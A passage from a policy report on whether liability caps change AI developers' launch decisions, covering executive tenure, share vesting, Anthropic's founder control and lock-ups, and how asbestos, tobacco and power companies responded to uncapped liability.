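Long-tail liability brings claims years or decades after the conduct that caused the harm. The usual worry is that an executive can take the danger seriously and still expect to leave before anyone pays for it. Asbestos is the standard example, because the diseases it causes take decades to appear. An AI disaster like the blackout would be obvious at once, but the lawsuits could last ten years. By then, the person who chose the launch date may have left the company and sold her shares.

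### One manager's share of the loss

Suppose a manager expects to stay for five years and is about to launch a model with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of a disaster while she is there is about 2.5%. If the company pays damages ten years after a disaster, the first payment can't come until about year 11, when she expects to be gone. If her pay depends only on each year's profits, she earns a bonus in every year there that the model makes money and bears none of the damages. She might still lose her job over a disaster, but a liability cap wouldn't change that risk.

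Shares can extend a manager's horizon, because their price depends on what investors expect the company to earn and pay. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and she holds $100 million of its shares. As in the earlier worked example, a disaster would cost the company an average of $250 billion in damages without a cap, or $10 billion with a $20 billion cap. If investors discount future payments at 8% a year, the uncapped $250 billion, due in ten years, is worth $116 billion now. The share price would fall by 11.6% as soon as the disaster happened, and the manager would lose $11.6 million.

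Suppose also that waiting would cost the company $850 million and remove the danger for all five years. The company should wait if there is no cap, because it would avoid expected damages worth about $2.9 billion. The manager's own share of the cost of waiting is $85,000, and her decision depends on how long she keeps her shares:

| Manager's pay | Her expected loss, no cap | Her expected loss, $20 billion cap | Decision |
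|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on yearly profits, no shares | $0 | $0 | Launches either way |
| Shares, all sold after one year | $58,000 | $2,300 | Launches either way |
| Shares, a fifth sold at the end of each year | $173,000 | $6,900 | Waits only without the cap |
| Shares, all kept for five years | $287,000 | $11,500 | Waits only without the cap |

A liability cap changes the launch decision of the manager who keeps her shares, but not of the one who sells after a year, who would launch with or without the cap.

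The table assumes that investors react when the disaster happens. If they could see the danger at launch, the price would drop by about 0.29% that day, and the manager would lose $287,000 even if she sold the same afternoon. Selling lets her avoid the loss only if the buyers don't know about the danger. That seems the likelier case for a frontier model, because when the company skips a test, outsiders have no results to look at. If investors ignored the lawsuits until the final judgment, even the manager who kept her shares for five years would lose nothing.

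### How long executives stay

Five years is a fairly short tenure for a chief executive. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), the average tenure at 1,500 listed US companies fell to 8.5 years, though nearly 40% of the US chief executives who left in 2025 had served less than five. Chen (2026), in *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker*, counted 64 departures from 500 companies in 2025, with an average tenure of 7.7 years and a median of 6.2. Tenures have not been shrinking steadily, however, as the S&P 500 average was roughly 7.5 years throughout the past decade, according to PwC's *Today’s CEOs*.

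Senior executives other than chief executives had been in their jobs for 4.7 years on average at S&P 500 companies in 2025, compared with 7.6 years for chief executives, according to QOSHE's *CEOs Stuck Around In A Tumultuous 2025* (2025). These figures count only time served so far, so full terms will be longer. Even so, most people who approve a launch at a typical large company will probably not be in the same post ten years later.

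John Downer points out in *Rational Accidents* (2024), in a passage that Trout quotes, that managers hold their positions for only a few years and that companies have to satisfy investors every quarter. He argues that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, however serious, and so makes those accidents hard to prevent.

In the example, a manager facing a 0.5% yearly risk of disaster has a 97.5% chance of leaving after five years without one. If she cut corners and doubled the risk, she would still have a 95% chance. A board that judged managers by their results could hardly tell a careful manager from a careless one, and it would probably prefer whichever one launched sooner.

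Trout adds that many sociological studies have found that managers resist safety spending that reduces profits, but accepts that this alone doesn't prove they spend too little. Insurance premiums, unlike damages, would come due during the manager's tenure. With the numbers above, an insurer covering $20 billion would need to charge at least $23 million a year, even after allowing for the ten-year wait. Underwriters can have short horizons too, since they may earn more by selling policies today and leaving the claims to their successors. Trout thinks insurance regulation limits this problem fairly well.

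### What executives do when their shares vest

Companies usually pay executives partly in shares that vest over several years, so an executive can't sell them until a set date and normally loses them by leaving earlier. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) cites research showing that most grants take three to five years to vest fully. That is long enough for a disaster soon after launch to reduce an executive's pay, but much shorter than the ten-year wait for damages.

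In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets. But an executive who would trim a research budget to meet a routine earnings target might not accept a small chance of a catastrophe for the same purpose.

Edmans and colleagues studied chief executives' behavior using the amount of stock and the number of options due to vest each quarter. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. Comparing companies by how many shares their chief executives sold would have been less reliable, because a chief executive who expects bad times may both sell shares and cut investment.

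When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more stock in that quarter, 16% above the average. Growth in spending on research, equipment and buildings also fell by an annualized 0.2% of the company's total assets, a modest change equal to 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives concentrated their sales just after the forecasts came out.

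The result held when Edmans and his co-authors used only grants that were at least two years old, which makes it less likely that boards had timed the vesting dates to match periods with few good investments. Other costs didn't fall, though one would expect them to if the chief executives had been cutting waste. Ladika and Sautner separately found that investment fell when an accounting change led some companies to let options vest earlier.

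This doesn't prove the cuts were harmful, since the researchers could see how much companies invested but not whether the canceled projects were worthwhile. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges the difficulty of showing that such actions reduce a company's long-term value. The effect was generally weaker among younger chief executives, who have more of their careers to lose, which fits the idea that horizons matter.

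Evidence about conduct that ends up in court is more mixed. Edmans and colleagues cite one study that linked executives' vested stock to corporate fraud and another that found no link between executives' total holdings and accounting fraud. They also cite research linking vesting to less risk-taking, so executives who are about to sell don't always take more risks. Fraud is also deliberate, whereas a developer that releases a model too early may sincerely think it is safe.

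These findings suggest that short horizons could speed up or slow down scaling, but would more predictably encourage early releases. An executive who wants higher profits this quarter has a reason to buy less computing power, which would slow scaling. But investors in AI companies often reward growth more than profit, so an executive about to sell shares might prefer to announce a huge new data center. Either executive has a reason to launch a finished model sooner with less testing, because an early launch tends to help both growth and profit.

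### Founders with large stakes

Anthropic's founders are in a very different position from a hired manager who will leave in five years. All seven have been there since 2021, and they have arranged to keep much of their control. Anthropic issued a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters but has no claim on profits (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A company owned by the founders holds the share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). The arrangement ends only after 90 days with fewer than three founders in that company.

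They also have a lot of money at stake. Each founder sold about $280 million of stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026, but kept about 237 million shares, worth roughly $19 billion on November 24 (Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*, 2026). The sale was about 1.4% of Dario Amodei's holding. Vesting makes little difference to people with this much stock. The options and stock units granted in 2026 to Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are less than 2% of each one's holding, based on figures in Gerut's *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026).

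Gerut estimates that each founder owns between 1.4% and 1.5% of the company. In the earlier example, a founder with 1.4% would lose about $12 million by waiting and avoid an expected loss of $40 million. With a $20 billion cap, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only $1.6 million. The founder would therefore launch with the cap but wait if there were none, as the company should if it cares only about money. A cap may therefore matter more at a company whose founders keep their shares than at one run by managers who are about to sell.

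Most of the founders' wealth also depends on one company. If Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, a founder would lose nearly $2 billion, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies would barely notice. This could make founders more cautious than other stockholders would like. But each founder now has $280 million in cash that a judgment against Anthropic is unlikely to reach, and may therefore not worry much about losing paper wealth.

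The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Giving shares away reduces both a founder's personal loss from a disaster and their personal cost of waiting by the same proportion, so the financial comparison stays the same. But money then matters less relative to the founder's other motives. A founder could eventually have great power over the company and very little financial exposure to it, because the founders would keep their say over the controlling vote even if they gave away 98% of their shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

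A trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they should neither lose money if a court awards huge damages nor gain any from an early launch. If they strongly influence release dates, neither short pay horizons nor a liability cap should matter much. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company in practice, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

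Supporters of founder control argue that it lets leaders ignore pressure for quick profits. Lichtenberg cites data on technology companies that went public in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This is some evidence that founder control doesn't ruin companies, but we can learn almost nothing from three years of returns about how a company handles a danger that might appear once in 200 years.

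### Employees and lock-ups

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company went public (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Some of them run the safety tests and advise the people who set launch dates.

A lock-up stops insiders from selling their shares for a period after a company goes public, customarily 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's rules were looser at first for everyone except the founders. Employees and other insiders could sell 10% of their locked-up shares, up to 315 million in total, on the first day of trading. Employees can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, and founders can sell 29% of theirs about 180 days after the listing.

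The lock-up on the remaining shares ends in stages over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee with fully vested shares could therefore sell all of them by about the end of 2027, like the manager in the table who sells after a year. Damages for a disaster in 2028 might not be due until 2038. Employees who receive new shares every year would still lose money if the price fell, but only on the shares they had not yet sold.

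Comparing the dates of launches and share sales could show whether the sales affect launches. The founders' first large opportunity to sell comes around May 2027, when 29% of a founder's holding would be worth $5.6 billion at the November 24 share price. If Anthropic behaved like the companies that Edmans and colleagues studied, it would probably favor good news, such as a new model, shortly before then. A launch in April 2027 would not prove this by itself, because Anthropic launches models often. Repeated launches just before sales, with unusually short testing, would be more worrying.

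### Musk's targets and directors' insurance

Elon Musk's pay rewards growth over a longer period. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before it went public in June 2026. Gerut reports that both awards depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other data centers in space. Together, the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

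Distant targets give Musk a reason to care about the company's survival, but they also encourage gambling. He gets nothing from an award whether he narrowly misses its target or a judgment ruins the company. If he thought SpaceX would miss a target without a risky launch, the award would give him a reason to go ahead. The shares he already owns give him a reason for caution, because their value would fall as expected damages rose.

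Executives might also fear being sued personally. Stockholders can sue directors and officers for ignoring a known danger, even those who have since left the company. But large companies normally buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for the defense and for most settlements up to a limit. These policies generally exclude deliberate fraud, so they best protect an executive who acted hastily but honestly. For that executive, the threat of a personal lawsuit probably adds little to the fear of a falling share price.

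### If powerful AI arrives soon

Many AI leaders expect the yearly risk to grow quickly rather than stay constant. Amodei's September 2026 warning about a swarm of AI agents concerned the next six to twelve months. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves itself, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If Anthropic is right about how close such AI is, most of today's leaders will still be in charge when the danger is greatest.

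Suppose a model would be in use for 20 years, with a 0.5% chance of disaster each year. The total chance of a disaster is about 9.5%, but a manager who leaves after five years is there for only about a quarter of that risk. If the whole 9.5% fell within those five years, her expected loss on $100 million of shares held throughout would rise from $287,000 to $1.1 million. The ten-year wait for damages would also matter less, because investors would see the disaster and sell immediately.

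A belief that powerful AI is near can also shorten a leader's horizon. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide which company wins may consider a delay of a few weeks far worse than a cost of $850 million. They may also find it hard to care about a court judgment in 2037, when AI could have changed the economy beyond recognition.

Some harms would take years to appear. AI now writes a large share of new software, and a model could leave a flaw in thousands of programs that goes undiscovered by attackers for ten years. Until then, investors would have no reason to mark down the developer's shares, and the people who approved the model could sell theirs at full price.

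## How did asbestos, tobacco and power companies act under uncapped liability?

Asbestos companies sold a product that caused diseases decades later, and an AI developer would be in roughly the same position if a software flaw stayed hidden for ten years. No general law limited the damages the asbestos companies could owe. Cigarette makers and many power companies have also faced uncapped liability, and lawsuits in all three industries have exposed a good deal of what managers knew and what they did about it.

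### Asbestos

Doctors universally accepted by the mid-1930s that asbestos dust was hazardous, Judge Wisdom wrote in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Johns-Manville, the largest US asbestos company, knew of the danger. In 1933 it settled lawsuits by 11 sick employees for a total of $30,000, and their lawyer promised not to bring any more. Two years later its attorney and the president of another asbestos company agreed in letters that the less publicity asbestos disease got, the better. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers who still felt well that their X-rays showed early lung damage.

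These managers could foresee the disease but had little reason to fear lawsuits. States covered asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs, under workers' compensation laws, which give injured employees fairly small fixed payments and generally bar them from suing their employer. In effect, the laws capped what a company owed its own workers.

People who didn't work for an asbestos manufacturer could still sue one, but for decades hardly any did. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed that it dissolved in the lungs. He learned that he had asbestosis in January 1969, sued 11 manufacturers that October, and died before the trial.

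Early statistics understated the danger of asbestos because asbestosis usually takes 10 to 25 years or more to show. A 1945 survey of insulators in Navy shipyards found only three cases, but 95% of the men had done the job for less than ten years. When Selikoff and colleagues examined 1,522 insulators in the New York area for a 1965 study, almost half had signs of the disease. An AI developer could likewise underestimate a model's risks after a first year without problems if the model's faults take longer to appear.

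The manufacturers had never tested how their insulation affected the people who used it. Johns-Manville began printing a caution on its packages in 1964, but the caution didn't mention that the dust could kill. The jury found six companies liable and set the damages at $79,436, including what four others had already paid to settle. The appeals court upheld the verdict in September 1973.

Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to follow the science and test their own products, so a company could not excuse itself by saying it had never looked. He also cited a case about a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. The maker argued that the risk was too small to mention, but the court disagreed. Judges may therefore take a remote risk seriously even when managers don't, though printing a warning costs far less than delaying an AI model.

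Borel's award was small as well as late. Discounted at 8% a year, the rate used earlier for a manager's shares, $79,436 in 1973 was worth about $4,600 in 1936, or $460 for each of the ten companies that split the payment. The verdict mattered because thousands of other workers could now make the same claim.

US asbestos use peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973, the year of the *Borel* ruling. It fell to about 359,000 tons in 1980, 4,650 tons in 2003, and less than 775 tons in each year from 2013 to 2018. Liability surely contributed to the fall, but more than half of it had happened by 1980, before most of the eventual claimants had sued.

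Other pressures began at about the same time. The federal government set its first workplace limit on asbestos dust in 1971 and banned most spraying of asbestos insulation in 1973. Manufacturers also switched to substitutes such as cellulose fiber and to alternatives such as plastic pipe, according to Earth Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month*. World consumption fell later, during the 1980s, according to Virta's *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000* (2003). By 2000, six countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, accounted for more than 80% of world consumption. Asbestos companies in most of those countries faced much less risk from lawsuits than American companies did, but they also faced looser regulation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of liability from that of regulation.

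*Borel* also did not settle the question of blame. In 1981 a trial judge ruled that later claimants would not have to prove again that asbestos insulation was unreasonably dangerous. The Fifth Circuit overturned that ruling in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* in 1982, partly because it was unclear exactly what the *Borel* jury had decided.

Manville, formerly Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy that August with about 16,500 lawsuits pending, long after the managers who had kept quiet in the 1930s were gone. It filed because so many people had yet to fall ill. Although it had enough cash at the time, it expected asbestos claims to cost about $2 billion, more than its net worth. A trust for the victims took over much of the company's stock, but for many years it paid only 5% to 10% of the agreed value of most claims.

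Asbestos is therefore good evidence that companies neglect liability decades away. We can infer little from it about how they treat a 1 in 1,000 danger, because asbestos harmed most of the men who spent their working lives installing it.

### Why cigarette companies kept winning

Cigarettes also tend to kill people decades after they start smoking, but for over 30 years tobacco companies won every case that smokers brought. According to *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame*, the companies denied for years that smoking was unsafe. In the 1980s, when they could no longer deny it, they argued that everyone knew the risks, so anyone who smoked had accepted them.

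A New Jersey jury finally found for a smoker's family in 1988, in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. Company documents and former employees' testimony were decisive because they indicated that the industry had concealed what it knew. But an appeals court threw out the $400,000 award, and the family eventually dropped the case.

Americans smoked a record 640 billion cigarettes in 1981 and about 465 billion in 1998. Tobacco companies were winning the lawsuits against them, so litigation can't explain much of that fall. Health warnings, taxes and smoking bans are more plausible causes.

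However, fear of lawsuits did affect research. Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, wrote that the industry's scientists had not been allowed to contribute to the problem of smoking and health "because of the liability suit situation". *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005) quotes this from an article about a lawsuit in which lawyers asked Wakeham about a "gentleman's agreement" between the companies not to do biological research in-house.

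Lawyers also influenced the research that the industry did fund. In its proposed findings for a later case against the companies, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended which projects to approve and that six manufacturers followed the recommendations. Proposed findings present only one party's case, but in 2006 the judge ruled that the companies had engaged in fraud for decades and strongly criticized their lawyers' role.

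Tobacco companies also had reasons other than liability to avoid research. According to the article that Givelber quotes, they worried about how legislators, regulators and the public would view bad results. Studying how to make cigarettes less toxic would also have cast doubt on their claim that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful.

### How liability can suppress a safer product

If a guest falls down a dark staircase and the owner installs a light the next day, the light suggests that the owner could have prevented the fall. Courts usually don't let the guest use the light as evidence of fault, because owners might otherwise leave their stairs dark. But the rule has many exceptions, and Givelber argues that a manufacturer can't count on its protection.

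Most companies have reason to fix a known danger, because they would otherwise be liable to everyone it injures in the future. Cigarette companies had less reason. Juries already blamed smokers for their own illnesses, so future claims seemed unlikely to cost much. A company also could not be at fault for failing to make a safer cigarette if nobody knew how, and selling one would have destroyed that defense.

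In a hypothetical example, a cigarette company's past sales have caused $10 billion of harm, and its future sales will cause another $10 billion, or $5 billion if it switches to a safer cigarette. The company expects to pay for only 1% of the harm, but selling the safer cigarette would help past smokers prove their cases, and it would then pay for 3% of the harm to them. Switching would add $200 million to the cost of old claims and save only $50 million on new ones, so the company keeps the safer cigarette off the market.

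Now suppose that courts already make the company pay for half of all the harm, and that switching to the safer product raises the share it pays of past smokers' harm from 50% to 52%. The switch still adds $200 million to the cost of old claims, but it saves $2.5 billion on new ones. The same law now strongly favors the safer product, which it discouraged in the first case because liability was weak and might become stronger.

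Frontier developers are closer to the first case, since hardly anyone has won damages from them for a large disaster. Unlike a cigarette company, a developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours, so it need not have millions of past customers whose injuries are still developing. Developers should therefore feel little temptation to avoid launching a safer model. They have a stronger temptation to avoid research that could help plaintiffs, as van der Merwe and colleagues warned. The duty to test in *Borel* gives developers a reason to do such research, but only if claimants can show what a test would have found.

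Givelber notes that direct evidence of liability making products less safe has been hard to find, so the cigarette Liggett never sold has attracted a lot of attention.

### Liggett's Project XA

Liggett, a struggling cigarette maker, spent 12 years and $15 million developing a cigarette treated with palladium, a metal that made the tobacco burn more completely, according to SourceWatch's *Project XA*. Liggett's tests indicated that the smoke was much less likely to cause cancer. The cigarette was ready for commercial production in 1978, but Liggett never sold it.

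James Mold, the assistant director of research, later testified that after 1975 lawyers attended every meeting on the project and collected everyone's notes afterwards. He said the legal department seized on any problem "in an attempt to kill the project". But when asked why the company had not sold the product, he said he could not be sure, because he "wasn't in the management circles that made the decision", according to SourceWatch.

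The law firm Jones Day was better placed to know why Liggett canceled the launch, because it had reviewed the industry's internal records while defending R.J. Reynolds, one of Liggett's rivals. In its review, which Givelber quotes, the firm wrote that Liggett canceled because of "fear of litigation and pressure exerted by its competitors", and then used its patent to keep others from making the product. The firm wrote the review to prepare for trial, not for the public, so it had little reason to invent a motive that made the industry look bad.

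Lawrence Meyer, formerly Liggett's outside lawyer, testified about the project for the state of Washington in 1998. The Seattle Times' *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research* reports that his evidence included accounts of conspiracy and threats. Those accounts fit the second reason better than the first. A cigarette advertised as safer would have implied that every other brand was dangerous, so Liggett's rivals had good reason to want it stopped.

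Fear of liability therefore probably helped end the project, but nobody can say whether Liggett would have gone ahead if its rivals had left it alone. Liability didn't stop every attempt. In 1988 Reynolds test-marketed Premier, a cigarette that mostly heated tobacco instead of burning it, and withdrew it the next year because smokers disliked it.

Here, competitors pressed a company not to launch at all, whereas in the models of AI races discussed earlier, competition pushes companies to launch too soon. If AI developers agreed to limit certain kinds of testing, each could feel safe that the others wouldn't make it look bad by comparison.

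### The 1998 settlement

Individual smokers had failed in court, but state governments succeeded by suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Against a state, the companies could not easily argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. The other four states had already settled.

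The companies almost immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, or roughly a fifth. Americans smoked about 435 billion cigarettes in 1999, about 6% fewer than the year before. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts smoking by about 4%, so the price increase alone could account for the drop.

The settlement worked much like a tax, and smokers paid most of the cost. Each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so a company that made a safer cigarette would owe just as much per pack. This resembles Trout's claim that a very large liability can reduce a company's activity without making it more careful. The settlement also gave the companies some certainty about what they would owe the states.

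### Wildfires and PG&E

A power line can start a fire that destroys a town in an afternoon, and investigators can usually work out whose line it was. In California, a utility can owe compensation for all the property its equipment burns even if it was not negligent, under a doctrine called inverse condemnation (Claims Journal, *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire*, 2026). This rule raises q, the chance of having to pay, in the formula for expected liability.

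For years the risk of wildfire liability mattered little to shareholders, because utilities expected regulators to let them recover wildfire costs from customers. San Diego Gas & Electric paid about $2.4 billion in claims after fires in 2007. In 2017 regulators refused to let it pass the last $379 million on to customers. Shareholders then knew they might have to pay for a fire even when the utility's liability didn't depend on fault.

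Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, soon faced far larger claims. Its lines started several fires in 2017, and in November 2018 a worn hook on an old transmission tower failed and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, estimating that it might owe more than $30 billion. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It settled the claims for $25.5 billion, but it paid the victims' share partly in PG&E stock, and the victims' trust has paid only about 70% of the value of approved claims.

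The clearest change in PG&E's behavior was its use of preventive shutoffs, in which a utility cuts the power before a windstorm so that a damaged line can't start a fire. San Diego Gas & Electric had been doing this regularly since 2013. PG&E first did it in October 2018, a year after its 2017 fires. It considered a shutoff just before the Camp Fire and called it off, though its program didn't yet cover the kind of high-voltage line that failed. In October 2019, during the bankruptcy, it cut power to more than 700,000 customers in a single shutoff. In 2021 it announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of power lines.

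PG&E may also have overreacted. Customers bore most of the harm from the 2019 shutoffs, including spoiled food, closed shops and medical equipment that stopped working, and regulators later fined the company $106 million for handling the shutoffs badly. A utility loses little revenue from a two-day shutoff but could owe billions for a fire, so it may cut the power more often than its customers would want.

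PG&E faced other pressures besides liability. A 2018 state law required utilities to produce detailed wildfire plans every year, prosecutors were investigating the company, and many Californians wanted the state to take it over. Still, the timing suggests that the losses led PG&E to start shutting off power to prevent fires. The company had known for a decade that power lines could start ruinous fires, and shutoffs were already in use elsewhere in California, but it adopted them only after its own fires had cost billions of dollars.

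### California's wildfire fund

In 2019 the legislature created a fund of about $21 billion to help utilities pay for future fires, half from shareholders and half from customers. According to Halvorsen (2026), *PG&E Cuts $2B in Grid Investment*, the utility pays claims first, and the fund reimburses it for losses above its insurance. The utility keeps the money unless regulators find that it acted imprudently, and they presume that it acted prudently if it holds a valid safety certificate.

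In California, even an imprudent utility normally has to repay the fund only up to a cap based on its investment in power lines. The cap doesn't apply if the utility lacked a safety certificate or consciously disregarded safety. Preventive shutoffs and work on power lines continued after 2019, so the cap didn't visibly make the utilities careless. But regulators demanded much of this work, so a cap without safety conditions might have done harm.

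The three large utilities share the fund, so one company's fire can leave the others without protection. PG&E supplies about 64% of the utilities' contributions, but a fire started by Southern California Edison can use up all the money.

That danger became real in January 2025, when the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. In August 2026 the county fire department concluded that electricity had arced on an Edison transmission tower that had been out of service since 1971. Lawyers for the victims say a surge on a nearby live line briefly reenergized the idle one. The people who decided to leave it standing had probably retired long before the fire.

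About 38,000 plaintiffs have sued Edison (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*). Edison argues that a line idle for over 50 years no longer counts as public infrastructure, so the rule of liability without fault shouldn't apply to it. A judge refused in October to decide that point without a trial, and the first trial should begin in late January 2027. Meanwhile, Edison has offered victims more than $750 million through its own compensation program (Claims Journal, 2026, *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims*). The company can therefore argue for years about whether it owes anything, even under one of the strictest liability rules in the country.

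### Oregon and Maui

PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway, had 20 months to learn from PG&E's bankruptcy before four fires in Oregon damaged more than 2,000 properties during a windstorm in September 2020. Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility's Wildfire Lawsuits Head to Oregon Supreme Court* (2026) reports that victims claim PacifiCorp skimped on trimming trees and had no plan to shut off the power in time. PacifiCorp denies negligence.

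In 2023 a jury found PacifiCorp at fault for wildfires, and 201 plaintiffs won $1.25 billion, or about $6.2 million each. An appeals court threw out the verdict and the awards in April 2026 because the trial judge had told jurors they could assume the evidence applied to every victim, though the fires were separate. The Oregon Supreme Court heard the case in November and has since widened its review to ask whether the victims should have sued as a group, according to Focal News' *Oregon Supreme Court Widens Review of PacifiCorp Wildfire Class Action* (2026). PacifiCorp could owe tens of billions of dollars, or far less.

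PacifiCorp has already agreed to pay about $2.3 billion to other victims and $575 million to the federal government. Together these sums are more than half of the $5.1 billion that Berkshire paid for the company in 2006.

Hawaiian Electric had no program of preventive power shutoffs when fires on Maui killed 102 people in August 2023. It introduced one the following summer. The company and several other defendants agreed to a $4.03 billion settlement, of which Hawaiian Electric's share is about half. The victims will keep most of the money because a judge limited the lawyers' fees to $222 million, rather than the $1 billion they requested (Yerton 2026, *A Win For Survivors*). Investors who sued over losses on their shares settled for $47.75 million, and that settlement won final approval in October 2026 (Levine 2026, *Hawaiian Electric $47.75M Investor Deal Gets Final OK*).

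Kunreuther and Useem found that large companies sometimes react to disasters at other firms, but the utilities seem to have reacted only weakly. Although PG&E's bankruptcy was widely reported, managers in Oregon and Hawaii may have thought of it as a Californian problem, caused by the state's weather and unusual law.

### Can liability slow a company's growth?

In the summer of 2026 California's utilities asked legislators to limit their liability for wildfires, but the legislature adjourned without passing a plan. The utilities' shares fell sharply because investors feared uncapped losses, and the credit rating agency Fitch lowered Edison's outlook from stable to negative. Pedro Pizarro, the chief executive of Edison's parent company, said the uncertainty was adding hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of debt (Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers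 Depart*, 2026).

PG&E responded by postponing about $2 billion of the investment it had planned for 2027 (Vacar and Rasmus 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). Halvorsen says this is roughly 15% of its capital budget and that the cuts affect renewable energy projects, connections for new homes and infrastructure for data centers. Patti Poppe, PG&E's chief executive, blamed how California law assigns wildfire costs, which she said had made financing "increasingly difficult and expensive" (Khan 2026, *California utility CEO has meltdown at state over wildfire fiasco*).

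If Poppe is right, uncapped liability slowed a large company's expansion before any new disaster happened. Her own estimate of the danger hardly mattered, because investors and lenders charged PG&E more for capital based on theirs. The same could happen to a frontier developer that borrows heavily to build data centers. It would affect scaling more than releases, because building a data center takes far more money than launching a model that is already trained.

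Critics think PG&E is bluffing. In *No Bailout Blackmail*, Court and Nagy (2026) accuse the company of "crying wolf" to win a bailout. They work for Consumer Watchdog, a group that campaigns against the utilities. A Northern California builder makes a similar complaint in CalMatters' *While PG&E toys with lawmakers, its decision to delay work hurts California* (2026), arguing that the delays hurt communities still rebuilding after fires the utilities caused.

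PG&E has an obvious reason to exaggerate, because each delayed connection pressures legislators to give it what it wants. But its share price did fall, and Fitch had no stake in the bill. Liability probably raised the utilities' financing costs, while politics may have influenced how much work PG&E postponed and how much it publicized the delay.

### Comparing the three industries

| Industry | Probability of harm | Delay before claims | Certainty of blame | Response |
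|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | High for people with long exposure | 10 to 25 years or more | Clear cause, but hard to say whose product did the damage | No real warnings for decades; US use fell after 1973 |
| Tobacco | High for lifelong smokers | Decades | Juries blamed smokers until the late 1980s | Companies restricted research; prices rose in 1998 |
| Power lines | Low for one company in one year | Fire damage within hours, final payment after years | Usually clear whose line it was; no need to prove fault in California | Shutoffs and line work, mostly after a company's own first ruinous fire |

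Like a wildfire, the blackout described at the start of this report would be rare and sudden. But blame would be less certain than for a fire, because criminals would have carried out the attack. An AI developer may therefore give less weight to its liability than PG&E now does.

The power companies also had less to lose by being careful than AI developers do. PG&E can turn off a line without losing customers to a rival, because they can't easily switch utilities. An AI developer that holds back a model for two months might lose customers for good. But a developer can decide not to release a dangerous model at all, whereas a utility has to keep serving its area.

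Wildfires are also more likely than the AI disasters that worry legislators. Between 2018 and 2025, four utilities each had a fire that has cost them billions of dollars or probably will. Assuming, as a rough guess, that ten large utilities were exposed over those eight years, each had about a 5% chance of such a fire in any one year. If the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, the ten companies together would average one such fire a century, and most of their executives would retire without seeing one.

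## What other evidence shows firms changing course over rare, very large liabilities?

PG&E began cutting power to prevent fires only after its own fires had cost billions. Reactor makers and utilities before 1957, vaccine makers in 1976, and airlines in September 2001 all threatened to stop work unless someone protected them from a loss they had not yet suffered. Governments gave all three industries at least part of what they wanted, so we don't know how long the companies would have held out.

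### Reactors before 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. That year Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress that an accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer owned. By 1956 US companies had committed more than $150 million to five plants, but Time reported that none was under construction and that the main obstacle was a lack of liability insurance.

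By May 1956, insurers had formed pools offering about $60 million to $65 million in coverage per nuclear plant, according to *The Structure of Atomic Regulation*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. But the companies also wanted protection against damage above the insured amount.

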